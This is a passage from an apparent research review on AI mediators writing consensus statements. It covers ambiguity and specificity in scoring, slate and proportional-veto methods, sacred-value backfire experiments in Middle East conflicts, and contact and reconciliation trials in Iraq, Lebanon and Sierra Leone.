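Adding a commitment can therefore lower average approval and max-min agreement but never raise them. If the candidates include both a full statement and a stripped-down version, a system that maximises either score will choose the full one only if the two tie.

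Ambiguous words can add to this advantage. Suppose a phrase has two readings, and 60 per cent of a group would accept only the first while another 30 per cent would accept only the second. If everyone assumes the reading they like, the phrase gets 90 per cent approval, although neither reading would get more than 60 per cent on its own.

The argument fails if people dislike vagueness itself, and some evidence suggests they do. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures a statement's ambiguity by how far readers, simulated by an LLM, disagree about what it permits in concrete cases. The paper applies this measure to four online consultations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. More ambiguous statements did not have reliably higher max-min agreement in any of them. Among statements written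 by the Habermas Machine, the more ambiguous ones drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more neutral or "slightly agree" ratings, while the amount of disagreement changed little.

This is good evidence against the idea that vague statements are always more popular, but the simulated readers' scores correlated only moderately with those of real people (0.48) in a test on 20 university speech policies. None of the consultations concerned a conflict between hostile peoples. The study also compared different statements, whereas the argument above is about a statement and a shorter version of itself, so a system may still gain approval by deleting the one clause that a group objects to. Researchers could test this by showing some people a statement with its disputed clause and others the same statement without it.

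The scoring rule also affects whether vagueness lowers a statement's score. If vague wording moves someone from "strongly agree" to "slightly agree", the average of seven-point ratings falls, but the approval rate stays the same.

### What the scores leave out

In the example, 42 per cent of B disapproves of shared custody. The approval rate would be the same whether these people grumbled and complied or took up arms. A seven-point scale records more detail, but someone who strongly opposes a new parking charge and someone who would die for a shrine may both choose 1.

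The strength of people's views matters most with moral absolutists, who in survey experiments reject any trade-off over the disputed issue. If a system maximises average approval, other people's enthusiasm can make up for an absolutist's refusal. Max-min agreement, which maximises agreement in the group that agrees least, prevents group A's enthusiasm from making up for group B's refusal. But within group B, it still counts how many people agree and ignores how strongly the others object.

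Scoring each statement by how the least satisfied person rates it would protect a lone absolutist. It would also let one person who wants the other group expelled lower the score of every statement that allows that group to stay. A mediator has to decide which refusals deserve protection and can't work that out from approval scores.

The scores also don't show whether the two sides read the same words differently. Members of A might take "both peoples have national rights" to mean that B can run its own schools, while members of B take it to mean that B can have its own state. The approval rates of 85 and 80 per cent would then be for two different proposals.

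The method of Dong and colleagues could expose such a misunderstanding. The mediator would describe a case, such as B declaring independence, and ask each reader whether the statement permits it and whether it prohibits it. With "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the reader's judgment is

x = (permits + 1 − prohibits) / 2

This gives 1 for clear permission, 0 for clear prohibition and ½ if the statement does neither. If x̄ is the average judgment, disagreement about the case is

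d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

and a statement's ambiguity is the average of d over all the cases. Suppose all of A's readers think the statement prohibits independence and all of B's think it permits it. With equal numbers of readers from each side, x̄ is ½ and d is 1, the maximum. With 80 readers from A and 20 from B, d falls to 0.64, so a mediator should recruit equal numbers. It should also compare the two groups' answers directly, because d is also 1 when every reader finds the statement unclear.

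Asking an LLM how ambiguous a statement looks is a poor substitute for measuring actual disagreement. To expose this weakness, Dong and colleagues built a set of policies whose apparent ambiguity did not match the disagreement about them, and the LLM's ratings ranked them in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Direct ratings also did much worse than their method on the university speech policies.

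### Requiring statements to be specific

One remedy is to score specificity separately from support. *Agora* (2026) does this in its rubric for consensus statements, which gives "the wage should be fair" as an example that may be popular but low in quality. *Habermolt* scores statements from 1 to 5, giving a pure principle 1 and a statement that names an actor, an action and at least one binding detail 4. A mediator could discard statements below a minimum specificity score and then choose the remaining one with the highest agreement.

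Suppose the mediator in the example requires every statement to settle who governs the holy site. Only A's sole rule and shared custody remain. Max-min agreement selects shared custody, but average approval selects A's sole rule, which takes the site away from B and is worse than the empty statement it replaces. A specificity requirement is therefore safe only alongside a rule that protects the smaller group.

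Specific statements may also represent people less well. *Habermolt* compared ten ways of producing a statement in ten deliberations between AI agents representing human users, with two LLMs as judges. Statements from the platform's usual method, a Schulze vote, scored only 2.2 and 1.5 for how actionable they were. Statements from a single LLM told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

The two judges disagreed about how much less representative the specific statement was than the Schulze winner. Each compared the statements with a plain baseline from the point of view of each agent. In clear verdicts, one judge preferred the specific statement to the baseline 26 per cent of the time and the Schulze winner 62 per cent of the time. For the other judge, the figures were 87 and 93 per cent. More specific statements seem somewhat less representative, but there were too few deliberations, and no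 human judges, to tell by how much.

A mediator should also count "the parties do not agree on who should govern the site" as a specific statement. Otherwise the requirement to be specific forces it to propose an answer even when every answer is unacceptable to one side.

### Several statements instead of one

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that produces a slate of k statements instead of a single one, with each statement expressing a whole point of view. The method matches each of n people to one statement, and every statement gets an equal share of the people, up to rounding.

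They prove that the slate cannot ignore a group that is large enough to fill one place and united enough to share a statement. Write uᵢ(t) for how well statement t captures person i's view, and ω(i) for the statement matched to person i. The guarantee is that there is no group S, statement t and level θ for which all three of these hold:

- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(t) ≥ θ for every i in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S

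With 100 people and five statements, a group needs 20 members, so B just qualifies. With four statements it would need 25, and B would have no guarantee. The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because only one member of the group has to reach level θ. It assumes, too, that the LLM predicts people's views perfectly and always finds the best statement.

The method builds the slate one statement at a time. It looks for the statement and group of n/k people that make the group's least satisfied member as satisfied as possible. It then adds the statement, sets those people aside and repeats the search with everyone else, so a statement for B never has to please A.

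Matching each person to only one statement helps keep the slate specific. For example, a slate might have two places and represent two people. Each person has a specific statement that is worth 3 to them and 0 to the other, and two vague statements are each worth 2 to both. If satisfaction adds up across the slate, the vague pair gives each person 4 and the specific pair gives each person 3, so the vague pair wins. If only the matched statement counts, each person gets 3 from the specific pair and 2 from the vague pair, so the specific pair wins.

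Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion, using the written views of 100 US residents. Three of the five resulting statements were clearly pro-choice and one clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for it being legal in cases of special hardship. The researchers then matched a fresh sample of 100 people to the statements in blocks of 20, and 84 of them said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 for a slate that the same LLM wrote in one go. Much of the benefit may therefore come simply from allowing several statements.

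*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) extends the guarantee to statements of different lengths, so that the space given to a view reflects how many people hold it. Without such a rule, a view and its opposite could each fill half the page even if hardly anyone held one of them. Proportional space suits an opinion survey better than a conflict between two peoples, where B may refuse to accept only a fifth of the page. A mediator could instead give both sides equal space and print the number of supporters next to each statement.

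### A veto in proportion to size

A slate can describe a dispute over a holy site, but the two peoples still need one rule about who may enter it. Chooi and colleagues therefore return to choosing a single statement, and ask what would count as common ground when an LLM could write practically endless alternatives. Their answer gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group T blocks a statement if everyone in T prefers every statement in some set S to it, and

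μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε

Here μ(S) is the probability that the LLM's next draft belongs to S, and ε is a small margin of error. If ε is close to zero, a group containing a fifth of the population can block a statement when all its members prefer more than four-fifths of the LLM's drafts to it. The statements that no group can block form the proportional veto core.

In the worked example, the 96 per cent of B who reject A's sole rule make up 19.2 per cent of the population. To block it, they must all prefer more than 80.8 per cent of the drafts. They can do so if the LLM rarely proposes sole rule. But if it produced only the four statements in the table, each equally often, they could not block any of them, because the other three would make up just 75 per cent of the drafts. Whether B can veto a statement therefore depends on the model that writes the drafts. Chooi and colleagues accept that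 voters must find the mix of drafts broadly acceptable, but hostile parties could end up having to negotiate that mix too.

In their procedure for finding a statement in the core, the LLM writes a large set of drafts, and randomly chosen people take turns striking out the one they like least until a single draft remains. The number of drafts needed grows roughly with 1/ε² but doesn't depend on the size of the population, and Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Their formula requires about 48,000 drafts for a 5 per cent margin and a 5 per cent risk of failure. Nobody can read that many, so software would have to predict people's choices.

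Much smaller samples worked well in tests where an LLM simulated 100 voters with different backgrounds and each voting rule used only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers calculated the smallest ε at which no group could block the winner, so lower is better. On abortion, a veto rule averaged 0.0008, the Schulze method 0.011 and a random choice 0.061. The Schulze method did fairly well on average, so the main advantage of a veto rule is that it also protects minorities in unusual cases.

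LLMs that wrote their own common-ground statements were less dependable. When all the simulated voters were conservative, an LLM that combined 20 statements on abortion into one scored 0.23, worse than random choice at 0.18. Chooi and colleagues had expected this because developers train these models to suit the general population. A religious community in conflict with its neighbours may differ from that population even more than conservatives do.

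A proportional veto gives a lone absolutist little protection. One person in a hundred can block a statement only by ranking it below about 99 per cent of the drafts, so someone who regards a tenth of the drafts as sacrilege cannot block them all. For any ε above zero, the core contains at least one statement, so the procedure produces a winner even when the parties agree on nothing. Designers could include a draft stating that the parties found no acceptable terms, which people could strike out or keep like any other.

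## Survey experiments on sacred values

In survey experiments in the Middle East, researchers found that adding money to a peace deal made moral absolutists angrier. An approval score records their refusal as a low number, which wrongly implies that a better offer would raise it.

### Six peace deals

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. A peace agreement would probably need the cooperation of all three groups. Half the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

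Everyone in the experiments opposed compromise. The researchers classed people as absolutists if they rejected it no matter how much their own people would gain. Among the settlers, 46 per cent were absolutists about giving up any part of the Land of Israel. About 80 per cent of the refugees were absolutists about their right to return to their homes in Israel. Among the students, 54 per cent held both the right of return and Jerusalem sacred.

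Each survey included two hypothetical deals that would create a Palestinian state next to Israel. The researchers randomly gave a third of the participants a basic deal, which they called the taboo deal. Another third saw the same deal with a material benefit, and the rest saw it with a symbolic concession by the other side. One of the settlers' deals began "Israel would give up 99% of Judea and Samaria", using the biblical names for the West Bank.

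| Group | Compromise in the basic deal | Added benefit | Other side's symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claims to a right of return |
| Settlers | Recognise the historic legitimacy of the right of return, without admitting refugees | Peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's historic right to the Land of Israel |
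| Refugees | Give up the right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel renounces its claim to the West Bank, which it holds sacred |
| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and settle only in the Palestinian state | Peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognises the historic legitimacy of the right of return |
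| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for the wrongs done to them |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally renounces its claim to the West Bank, which it holds sacred |

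### The backfire effect

The researchers measured people's anger and disgust at the deal, and how much they expected their own side to support violence against it. The added benefit reduced both among settlers and students who were not absolutists but increased both among absolutists, a result known as the backfire effect. Ginges and colleagues had predicted this. They think people follow a moral rule against measuring a sacred value on the same scale as ordinary goods, and that a larger offer makes the comparison more obvious.

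The result in the table is all the more troubling for mediators because an offer can cause offence even when it doesn't come from an enemy or involve money. Payments from Israel angered absolutist students, and payments from the United States angered absolutist settlers. Absolutist settlers also reacted worse to a deal in which they would recognise the right of return if it promised them a life free of war and terrorism.

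The line between absolutists and everyone else is less clear than these results suggest. So many refugees were absolutists that the 2007 paper reports the backfire only for them. *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* (Sheikh, Ginges and Atran, 2013) later reported that offers in exchange for giving up the right of return had also backfired among people who did not class it as sacred. A mediator who asks only whether people hold a value sacred may therefore miss some of the people an offer would offend.

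### Concessions that cost the other side something

Ginges and colleagues tried to write symbolic concessions that would change nothing in practice. For example, the deal in which settlers would leave most of the West Bank already ruled out Israel taking in any refugees, so a Palestinian promise to give up the right of return added little on paper. Even so, absolutists in all three groups were less angry when the other side gave up something it held sacred.

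The concession considerably reduced extreme reactions. Among absolutist students, it multiplied the odds of intense anger and disgust by 0.518. It multiplied the odds of intense support for a violent response by 0.25 among settlers, and the odds that refugees would feel joy at hearing of a suicide attack by 0.519. These factors apply to odds, not percentages. If 20 per cent of the students had reacted with intense anger to the basic deal, a factor of 0.518 would lower that to about 11 per cent.

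The evidence is more mixed for violence than for anger. Absolutist refugees clearly expected less support for violence after a symbolic concession. The result for settlers was borderline, and the paper reports no such reduction for students.

Ginges and colleagues found that the other side's concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would be carried out peacefully and successfully. This is evidence against the explanation that the concessions made the deal more believable. The researchers suggest instead that people tolerate a sacred loss better when their opponents suffer a similar one.

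People can be less angry about a deal and still reject it. Atran (2025) recalls in *What Sustains Wars* that an overwhelming majority rejected the basic deals. In the experiments, refugees reacted less angrily when Israel recognised the historic legitimacy of the right of return, but for settlers the same recognition was the taboo compromise. A mediator who proposes it to calm one side should expect outrage from the other, unless the other side receives a concession of the same kind.

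### Money and sanctions in Iran

If offering people money to give up a sacred value backfires, threats might still work, since people usually dislike losses more than they like gains. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* with 1,997 Iranians recruited online. Most were men with a university degree, and more than half lived in Iran.

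In one experiment, 1,418 Iranians considered a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear energy programmes. Some read only about this deal, some read that the United Nations would also give Iran $40 billion, and some read that it would impose further sanctions if Iran refused. Fourteen per cent said that Iran should not stop its programme however great the benefits. Among these people, adding money or a threat lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. Everyone else reacted in much the same way to all three versions.

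Dehghani and colleagues also asked whether people thought the deal was meant to mislead Iranians, and controlling for this suspicion did not change the results. But they combined the money and the threat in their main analysis because reactions to the two did not differ significantly, so the evidence that threats alone backfire is weaker than the evidence that outside pressure of some kind does.

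The other experiment used the same deals but referred to nuclear weapons, and it found no backfire. Neither money nor threats made a detectable difference to the responses of the 75 participants, out of 579 (13 per cent), who held the weapons programme sacred. This may be because Iranians saw nuclear energy as more of a religious duty and a national value, while many of the country's religious leaders had declared nuclear weapons forbidden. It may also be chance, since the group was small and direct tests of whether the two programmes produced different patterns were not statistically significant (p = 0.067 for anger and 0.55 for approval).

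Dehghani and colleagues mention a proposal to call a value sacred only if offers for it backfire. This definition would protect the theory from failed experiments, because a value would no longer count as sacred if offers for it didn't backfire. It would also make the concept useless to a mediator, who needs to know which values are sacred before making an offer.

### Devoted actors

Sheikh and colleagues use the term "devoted actors" for people who regard the central issues of a conflict as sacred values. They contrast devoted actors with the rational actors of economic theory, who look for the most efficient way to reach a goal. In his review, Atran adds a second element, identity fusion, a feeling of being one with a group. Researchers can measure it by asking people to drag a small circle labelled "Me" towards a large circle representing the group. People who place the small circle at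 the very centre of the large one count as fused.

According to Atran, people who are fused with a group and hold its cause sacred report the greatest willingness to fight, die or make other sacrifices. In a representative survey of Gaza in January 2025, after 15 months of war, about a fifth of people fit this description. In Spain the figure was 12 per cent, and only after researchers had reminded people of terrorist threats. Among 613 Taiwanese whom an invasion would probably involve directly, such as reservists and emergency workers, it was 49 per cent. These surveys show that fusion, sacred values and willingness to sacrifice are correlated, but they can't establish which causes which.

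Sheikh and colleagues tested whether other people's opinions affect devoted actors. They asked 1,200 Palestinian adults to rank eight values, including Palestinian sovereignty over the borders and airspace of a future state. Before the ranking, some participants read that Palestinians felt strongly about this sovereignty, and others read that Israelis felt strongly that they had to deny it. A control group only thought about the conflict in general.

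The 84 per cent who held sovereignty sacred ranked it about the same in all three conditions. The rest ranked it 1.9 places below the average of the other values in the control group, 1.0 below after reading about Palestinian support, and 0.6 below after reading about Israeli opposition. For this second group, learning that the enemy rejected a demand seemed to make the demand more important. A mediator that passes each side's objections to the other could have the same effect.

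That conclusion is tentative, because sovereignty rose by nearly as much among flexible people who had read about the right of return instead, and each condition included only about 40 flexible people. Since both messages pushed sovereignty up the list, the experiment also doesn't show that devoted actors would resist pressure to move it down.

Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, tested whether social pressure could reduce people's willingness to fight. They recruited 30 men in Barcelona who supported Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani militant group, and asked how willing they were to fight and die for various values. They then showed the men invented averages, presented as the answers of the city's Pakistani community. When the average was lower than their own answer, the men became less willing to fight, and the effect was about as large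 for sacred values as for others. The men were also more outraged by the lower average when the value was sacred.

This was a very small study of stated willingness, but it suggests that people can keep a sacred value while becoming less willing to kill for it. That would be enough for a modus vivendi. A mediator can't invent the figures, but it could report real ones if most members of a community are less willing to fight than its militants assume.

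Offering people a different sacred good may not help if it does nothing for the cause they are defending. Sheikh and colleagues asked 555 Palestinians aged 11 to 19 to imagine an Israeli invasion and a chance to make the pilgrimage to Mecca instead of staying to resist. Among those who held Jerusalem, the right of return and the refusal to recognise Israel all sacred, three-quarters turned down the pilgrimage, compared with 61 per cent of the others.

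Devoted actors may also lose interest in a sacred issue more slowly. Young people who held the right of return sacred felt closer in time to the Nakba, the Palestinian exodus of 1948, than those who did not, although they were no worse at estimating how many years ago it had happened. If a mediator postpones a sacred issue, people may therefore not care less about it later.

### Are sacred values only "pseudo-sacred"?

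Some researchers doubt that people really refuse all trade-offs. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in laboratory experiments that people react with outrage when asked to exchange a sacred value for money. But such experiments also found that people modify these commitments fairly easily, which led to the claim that the values are only "pseudo-sacred". Hospitals and governments have limited budgets, so even people who call human life priceless have to decide how much to spend on saving it.

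Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009) developed this idea into a prediction in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*. They call an issue pseudo-sacred if people treat it as sacred when they are able to refuse a compromise, but trade it when they have to. Whether they are able to refuse depends largely on what happens if the talks fail.

In one experiment, 212 business students played representatives of a logging company and a Native American tribe. The company had bought the right to harvest 100,000 sugar pines in four groves on land that the tribe held sacred. Focusing on sacred issues led to more failed negotiations, worse joint results and harsher views of the opponent, but only when both sides believed they had a good alternative to an agreement.

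The students were playing a role, and none of them stood to lose land sacred to them. The result also has a kinder interpretation, which Tenbrunsel and colleagues partly acknowledge. If the company will cut down all four groves unless the tribe signs, giving up one may be the best way to protect the sacred land. Someone who makes that choice has sacrificed part of the land to save the rest, which is different from selling it.

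In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod (2008) reply to a related objection, that people who refuse enormous sums are holding out for something they want more, such as glory or eternal life. They argue that this explanation predicts nothing because it can be fitted to any behaviour after the fact. One of their examples is the Lakota Sioux, an impoverished people who have angrily rejected hundreds of millions of dollars for the Black Hills because they regard their claim to the land as a claim to their identity.

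Atran and Axelrod also describe interviews with families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers about how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. People found 100,000 dinars less acceptable than 10,000, and a million much less acceptable than either. If they had been bargaining for more money, the larger sums should have appealed to them more. They accepted a small payment for the loss of a wage earner or a house, apparently because it met a need and did not look like a price for the death.

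The two sides of this debate have mostly tested different things. Ginges and colleagues varied what people would gain from a deal, while Tenbrunsel and colleagues varied what they would have without one. People could easily refuse a bribe to compromise on a sacred value and still compromise when the alternative is worse. The threat of sanctions in the Iranian experiment comes closest to combining the two approaches, and it did not make people who held nuclear energy sacred any more willing to compromise. But sanctions would have hurt Iran's economy without taking away its nuclear programme. Researchers still need to test what absolutists do when refusing a deal would put the sacred thing itself at risk.

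### How much weight the experiments can bear

Random assignment is good evidence that the added benefits caused absolutists' anger. It doesn't prove that holding a value sacred made them react differently from other people, because researchers cannot randomly assign sacred values. In Iran, for example, people who held the nuclear programme sacred were also more religious and more nationalistic, and seemed closer to the regime.

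The main papers rely heavily on one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value (the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect). The backfire among settlers and students remains significant under a two-tailed test, since doubling its p-value of 0.0065 gives 0.013, below the usual limit of 0.05. But the p-value rises from about 0.06 to 0.12 for the drop in settlers' expected support for violence after a symbolic concession, and from 0.041 to 0.082 for the drop in approval among Iranians who held nuclear energy sacred, so neither result is significant under that test.

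A more serious weakness is that the deals were hypothetical and participants only stated their reactions. People can express fury at an imaginary treaty without consequences, and someone who says that her community would support violence may be wrong about her community. Atran offers some evidence that people react similarly to real offers. Shortly before Israel evacuated its settlers from Gaza, researchers presented settlers with the compensation the government was actually offering, and he reports that this made them readier to use violence against the government. In other studies, people refused to write "I don't believe in God" for real money, even though nobody would have known and they could have burned the paper afterwards.

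The refusals in the God experiment are hard to dismiss as posturing, since there was no audience. They show that people will give up money for a sacred value, but not that offering them money makes them more violent. The many cases in which fighters have died for a cause don't show this either. The experiments on peace deals recorded anger and expectations of violence, not violence itself.

Sheikh and colleagues cite more examples of the backfire effect, in disputes over Islamic law in Indonesia and over Kashmir and the Babri mosque in India. At least one of the four people who wrote the 2007 paper worked on each of these studies and on the Iranian ones. The studies also used different issues and deals, so they extend the original result without repeating it. An independent team could strengthen the evidence by retesting the original deals with a larger sample and an analysis plan published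 in advance.

Material offers probably anger some absolutists, but the evidence is too weak to predict how any particular community will react. The evidence for symbolic concessions is promising but more limited, because it comes mainly from the 2007 experiments.

### What a mediator should expect

None of these experiments used an AI mediator, so applying their results to one is a prediction. The clearest prediction is that a mediator could make a deal more popular and more dangerous at the same time. In an invented example, a group has 46 absolutists and 54 other members, and 2 of the absolutists and 16 of the others approve of a deal. Adding money wins over 11 more of the others and loses the 2 absolutists. Approval rises from 18 to 27 per cent, so a system that maximises approval would add the money, even though it makes the 46 absolutists angrier. Ginges and colleagues found these opposite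 reactions among absolutists and others.

Max-min agreement doesn't solve this problem either. A mediator would have to ask who regards an issue as non-negotiable and then measure those people's approval and anger separately.

Proposals that split the difference may cause similar trouble. The experiments did not vary how a deal divided a sacred good, so they don't show whether offering half of a holy city is worse than offering a third. But if absolutists object to anyone measuring a sacred good, they will probably object to percentages as well as dollars. A drafting system should also be careful about adding promises of peace and prosperity for everyone, because absolutists may see these as part of what they are being offered in exchange for the sacred good.

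Agreements involving sacred values can still include money. Atran and Axelrod think that symbolic gestures can make it possible to discuss material matters, and the families of suicide bombers accepted modest help with practical losses. A mediator might discuss compensation for a lost house separately from the question of who had a right to the land, and avoid wording that offers one in exchange for the other.

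Recognition from an adversary may help more than money, but a mediator cannot supply it. In the experiments, the adversary gave up something it held sacred, whereas a chatbot that tells a refugee her loss was real gives up nothing. An AI mediator could instead ask each side privately whether it would acknowledge a particular wrong or right if the other side did the same, and reveal the answers only if both agree. It should not include an acknowledgement in a draft before the side making it has consented, because making it can be taboo for that side, however much the other side values it.

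Some scholars would advise avoiding sacred values altogether. Atran quotes the political scientist Stephen Walt, who argues that moral language makes peace harder to reach and that the parties should bargain over things they can divide, such as territory and resources. *The Cost of Conviction*, a symposium abstract, gives this view some support. It reports studies in which presenting an issue in terms of sacred values rather than consequences made people less willing to compromise and more prone to outrage.

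Walt's advice works only if the parties can separate the divisible goods from the sacred ones. For nearly half of the settlers, the territory was sacred, so bargaining over it enraged them. The framing studies do give a mediator good reason not to introduce sacred language that the parties haven't used. For example, if a user complains about parking near a temple, a chatbot should not ask whether the street is sacred to her.

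In ordinary bargaining, people tend to see an opponent's sadness as weakness and take advantage of it. *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation* reports that this effect reverses when the issue is sacred. A system that rewrites messages to remove negative emotion might therefore delete a speaker's grief along with her insults, even though the grief could have moved the other side.

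An experiment with an AI mediator could adapt the original design by offering everyone the same deals but varying whether people believe the deals come from a program, a human mediator or the adversary. A program might cause less offence because people don't think it is trying to buy them. The 2007 results give little reason to count on this, since American money angered absolutist settlers even though the United States was not their enemy.

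## Trials of contact and reconciliation between hostile groups

People who are furious about a peace deal might react differently to it after meeting someone from the other side. Researchers have tested this for decades by bringing members of divided groups together in classrooms, on sports teams and at village ceremonies. Their results provide a human benchmark for AI mediators, and some suggest that a friendly meeting can make it harder for the weaker side to press its case.

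### How much contact reduces prejudice

In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice under the right conditions. Researchers usually list four: equal status in the situation, a shared goal, cooperation and the support of authorities. A 2006 review of 515 studies concluded that contact does reduce prejudice. But *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) points out that only 5 per cent of those studies were experiments. In the rest, people who were already less prejudiced may have sought out more contact.

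More recent reviews find smaller effects. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) analyses 41 experiments with 39,623 participants. It counts only the main outcomes that researchers had registered in advance, so that they could not select favourable ones afterwards. Contact alone improved relations by 0.08 standard deviations, which is comparable to raising the share of people who give a tolerant answer from 50 to 54 per cent. Contact combined with another component, such as training, improved them by 0.13 standard deviations.

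Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, reports a much larger average effect of 0.29 standard deviations from 61 experiments with in-person contact, but also finds signs that researchers had left weak results unpublished. The average among registered experiments was 0.15. Since Clochard's sample includes both contact alone and combined programmes, the two reviews roughly agree about the most trustworthy studies. A realistic benchmark is therefore around a tenth of a standard deviation.

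In-person programmes that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better in Lowe's analysis than those that didn't, although experiments that deliberately varied one condition tended to find that it helped. Clochard found smaller effects where groups had common goals, which may be because researchers wrote up experiments without common goals only when the results were strong. Either way, a mediator can't count on a shared task to bring hostile groups together.

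### Teammates and strangers

The best-known trial after a war took place in northern Iraq, where the Islamic State had driven out about 100,000 Christians in 2014. Many of them suspected their Muslim neighbours of complicity. For *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) recruited 42 amateur Christian football teams for two-month leagues. Each team received three extra players, and a random draw decided whether these were Muslims or fellow Christians. The analysis covers 183 to 459 Christian players, depending on the outcome measured.

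Christians with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more likely to say they would accept a mixed team next season. They were 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship prize, and 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims six months later. The last result could partly reflect teams staying together, although 15 per cent of the mixed teams later recruited other Muslim players.

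Mousa found that having Muslim teammates did not detectably change players' behaviour towards Muslim strangers. It made no clear difference to whether they attended a mixed dinner, used an $8 voucher at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, or donated a dollar to a charity that served everyone rather than to a Christian organisation. It also did not change how much players blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering, though those with Muslim teammates agreed more strongly that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary.

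A 40-minute drive to Mosul takes more time, money and courage than a vote recognizing someone's sportsmanship, so the trial can't fully separate distrust of strangers from the difficulty of acting on trust. But Lowe found the same pattern when comparing outcomes within experiments. Contact improved relations with the people participants had met more than it improved their views of the whole group. A peace process needs views of the whole group to improve, because most people on the two sides will never meet.

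Contact can also backfire. Mousa, Naumann and Scacco (2025), in *Intergroup Contact, Empathy Education, and Refugee-Native Integration*, studied about 890 young people in Lebanon, where Syrian refugees make up a quarter of the population. Over half of the participants had no friend from the other group. The researchers assigned participants to mixed or single-nationality classes that met two hours a week for 12 weeks. Some classes taught empathy, while others taught health and nutrition.

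Mixed classes had little effect on prejudice. They led young people to rate themselves as better at resolving conflicts, but made them less willing to attend the other group's social events. This reaction came mostly from the Lebanese and was stronger when mixed classes also taught empathy. Mousa and colleagues think some Lebanese felt their status was threatened or had bad experiences in class. Empathy lessons modestly reduced prejudice without this backlash. Neither approach changed the views of participants' parents.

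### Listening and being heard

*The power of being heard* (Bruneau and Saxe, 2012) tested whether the two sides in a conflict need different things from a meeting. It split a conversation into two roles. One person wrote about the hardships of life in their society, and the other summarised the account in their own words without commenting on it. The pair could see each other on silent video but communicated only by text. Participants did not know that their partner, always a member of the other group, worked for the researchers.

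The first study involved 47 white Americans and 76 Mexican immigrants in Arizona, soon after the state passed a harsh immigration law. The second involved 59 Israelis and 65 Palestinians, and added a control group who read an account from the other side and wrote their own, but had no partner. The table shows the average change in attitudes towards the other group on a 100-point scale.

| Group | Summarised the other side's account | Wrote an account that the other side summarised | Read and wrote without a partner |
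|---|---|---|---|
| White Americans | +6.8 | +2.9 | Not tested |
| Mexican immigrants | −4.2 | +1.5 | Not tested |
| Israelis | +5.6 | +2.9 | +3.4 |
| Palestinians | +1.5 | +8.2 | About 0 |

Bruneau and Saxe conclude that the stronger side gains more from listening and the weaker side from being heard. Each half of this conclusion is well supported in only one of the two places. Palestinians clearly gained more from being heard than from either alternative, but the small rise among Mexican immigrants could be due to chance. White Americans gained more from listening than from speaking, but the three conditions did not differ significantly among Israelis. The most worrying result for a mediator is the 4.2-point fall among immigrants who had to summarise a white American's troubles. Asking both sides to do the same exercise may alienate the weaker side, even though it looks fair.

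The accounts that Israelis and white Americans read in the listening exercise were partly forgiving, with lines such as "I know not all Israelis are like this." Bruneau and Saxe suspect that this kept listeners from feeling blamed and becoming defensive. A mediator could include similar lines, but only if the speaker believes them.

The second study had only about 20 people in each condition, and no significant effect remained after a week. The researchers did not measure whether people felt powerful or powerless, so power is a plausible but unproven explanation for the difference between the groups.

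### Forgiveness and its cost in Sierra Leone

In Sierra Leone, a local organisation called Fambul Tok ("Family Talk") held reconciliation ceremonies after the civil war of 1991 to 2002. More than 50,000 people had died in the war, many of them killed by people from their own villages. After months of preparation, villagers gathered for two days around a bonfire, where victims described what had happened to them and perpetrators asked for forgiveness. Nobody was punished, and participants received no money for taking part.

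Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2016), in *Reconciling after civil conflict increases social capital but decreases individual well-being*, tested the programme by randomly choosing which of 100 clusters of villages would receive it. According to *Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone*, a summary by the randomised-trials research centre J-PAL, they surveyed 2,383 people in 200 villages. Trust in former fighters rose by 22 per cent, and social networks were 11 per cent stronger. People joined more community groups and gave more to public facilities such as clinics.

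Forgiveness also rose. The researchers asked people who had been hurt in the war 12 questions about the person responsible, such as whether they spent time planning revenge. People who had lost a family member in the war were less forgiving than those who had suffered in other ways, and the programme increased forgiveness by an amount equal to about 30 per cent of that gap.

But the ceremonies worsened mental health. J-PAL reports signs of post-traumatic stress disorder in 11 per cent of people in the programme villages, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. Depression was 47 per cent more common and anxiety was 37 per cent more common. The benefits and the harms were still present 31 months later in the villages the researchers followed longest. These figures are averages for whole villages, where only about 40 per cent of the people surveyed had attended a ceremony.

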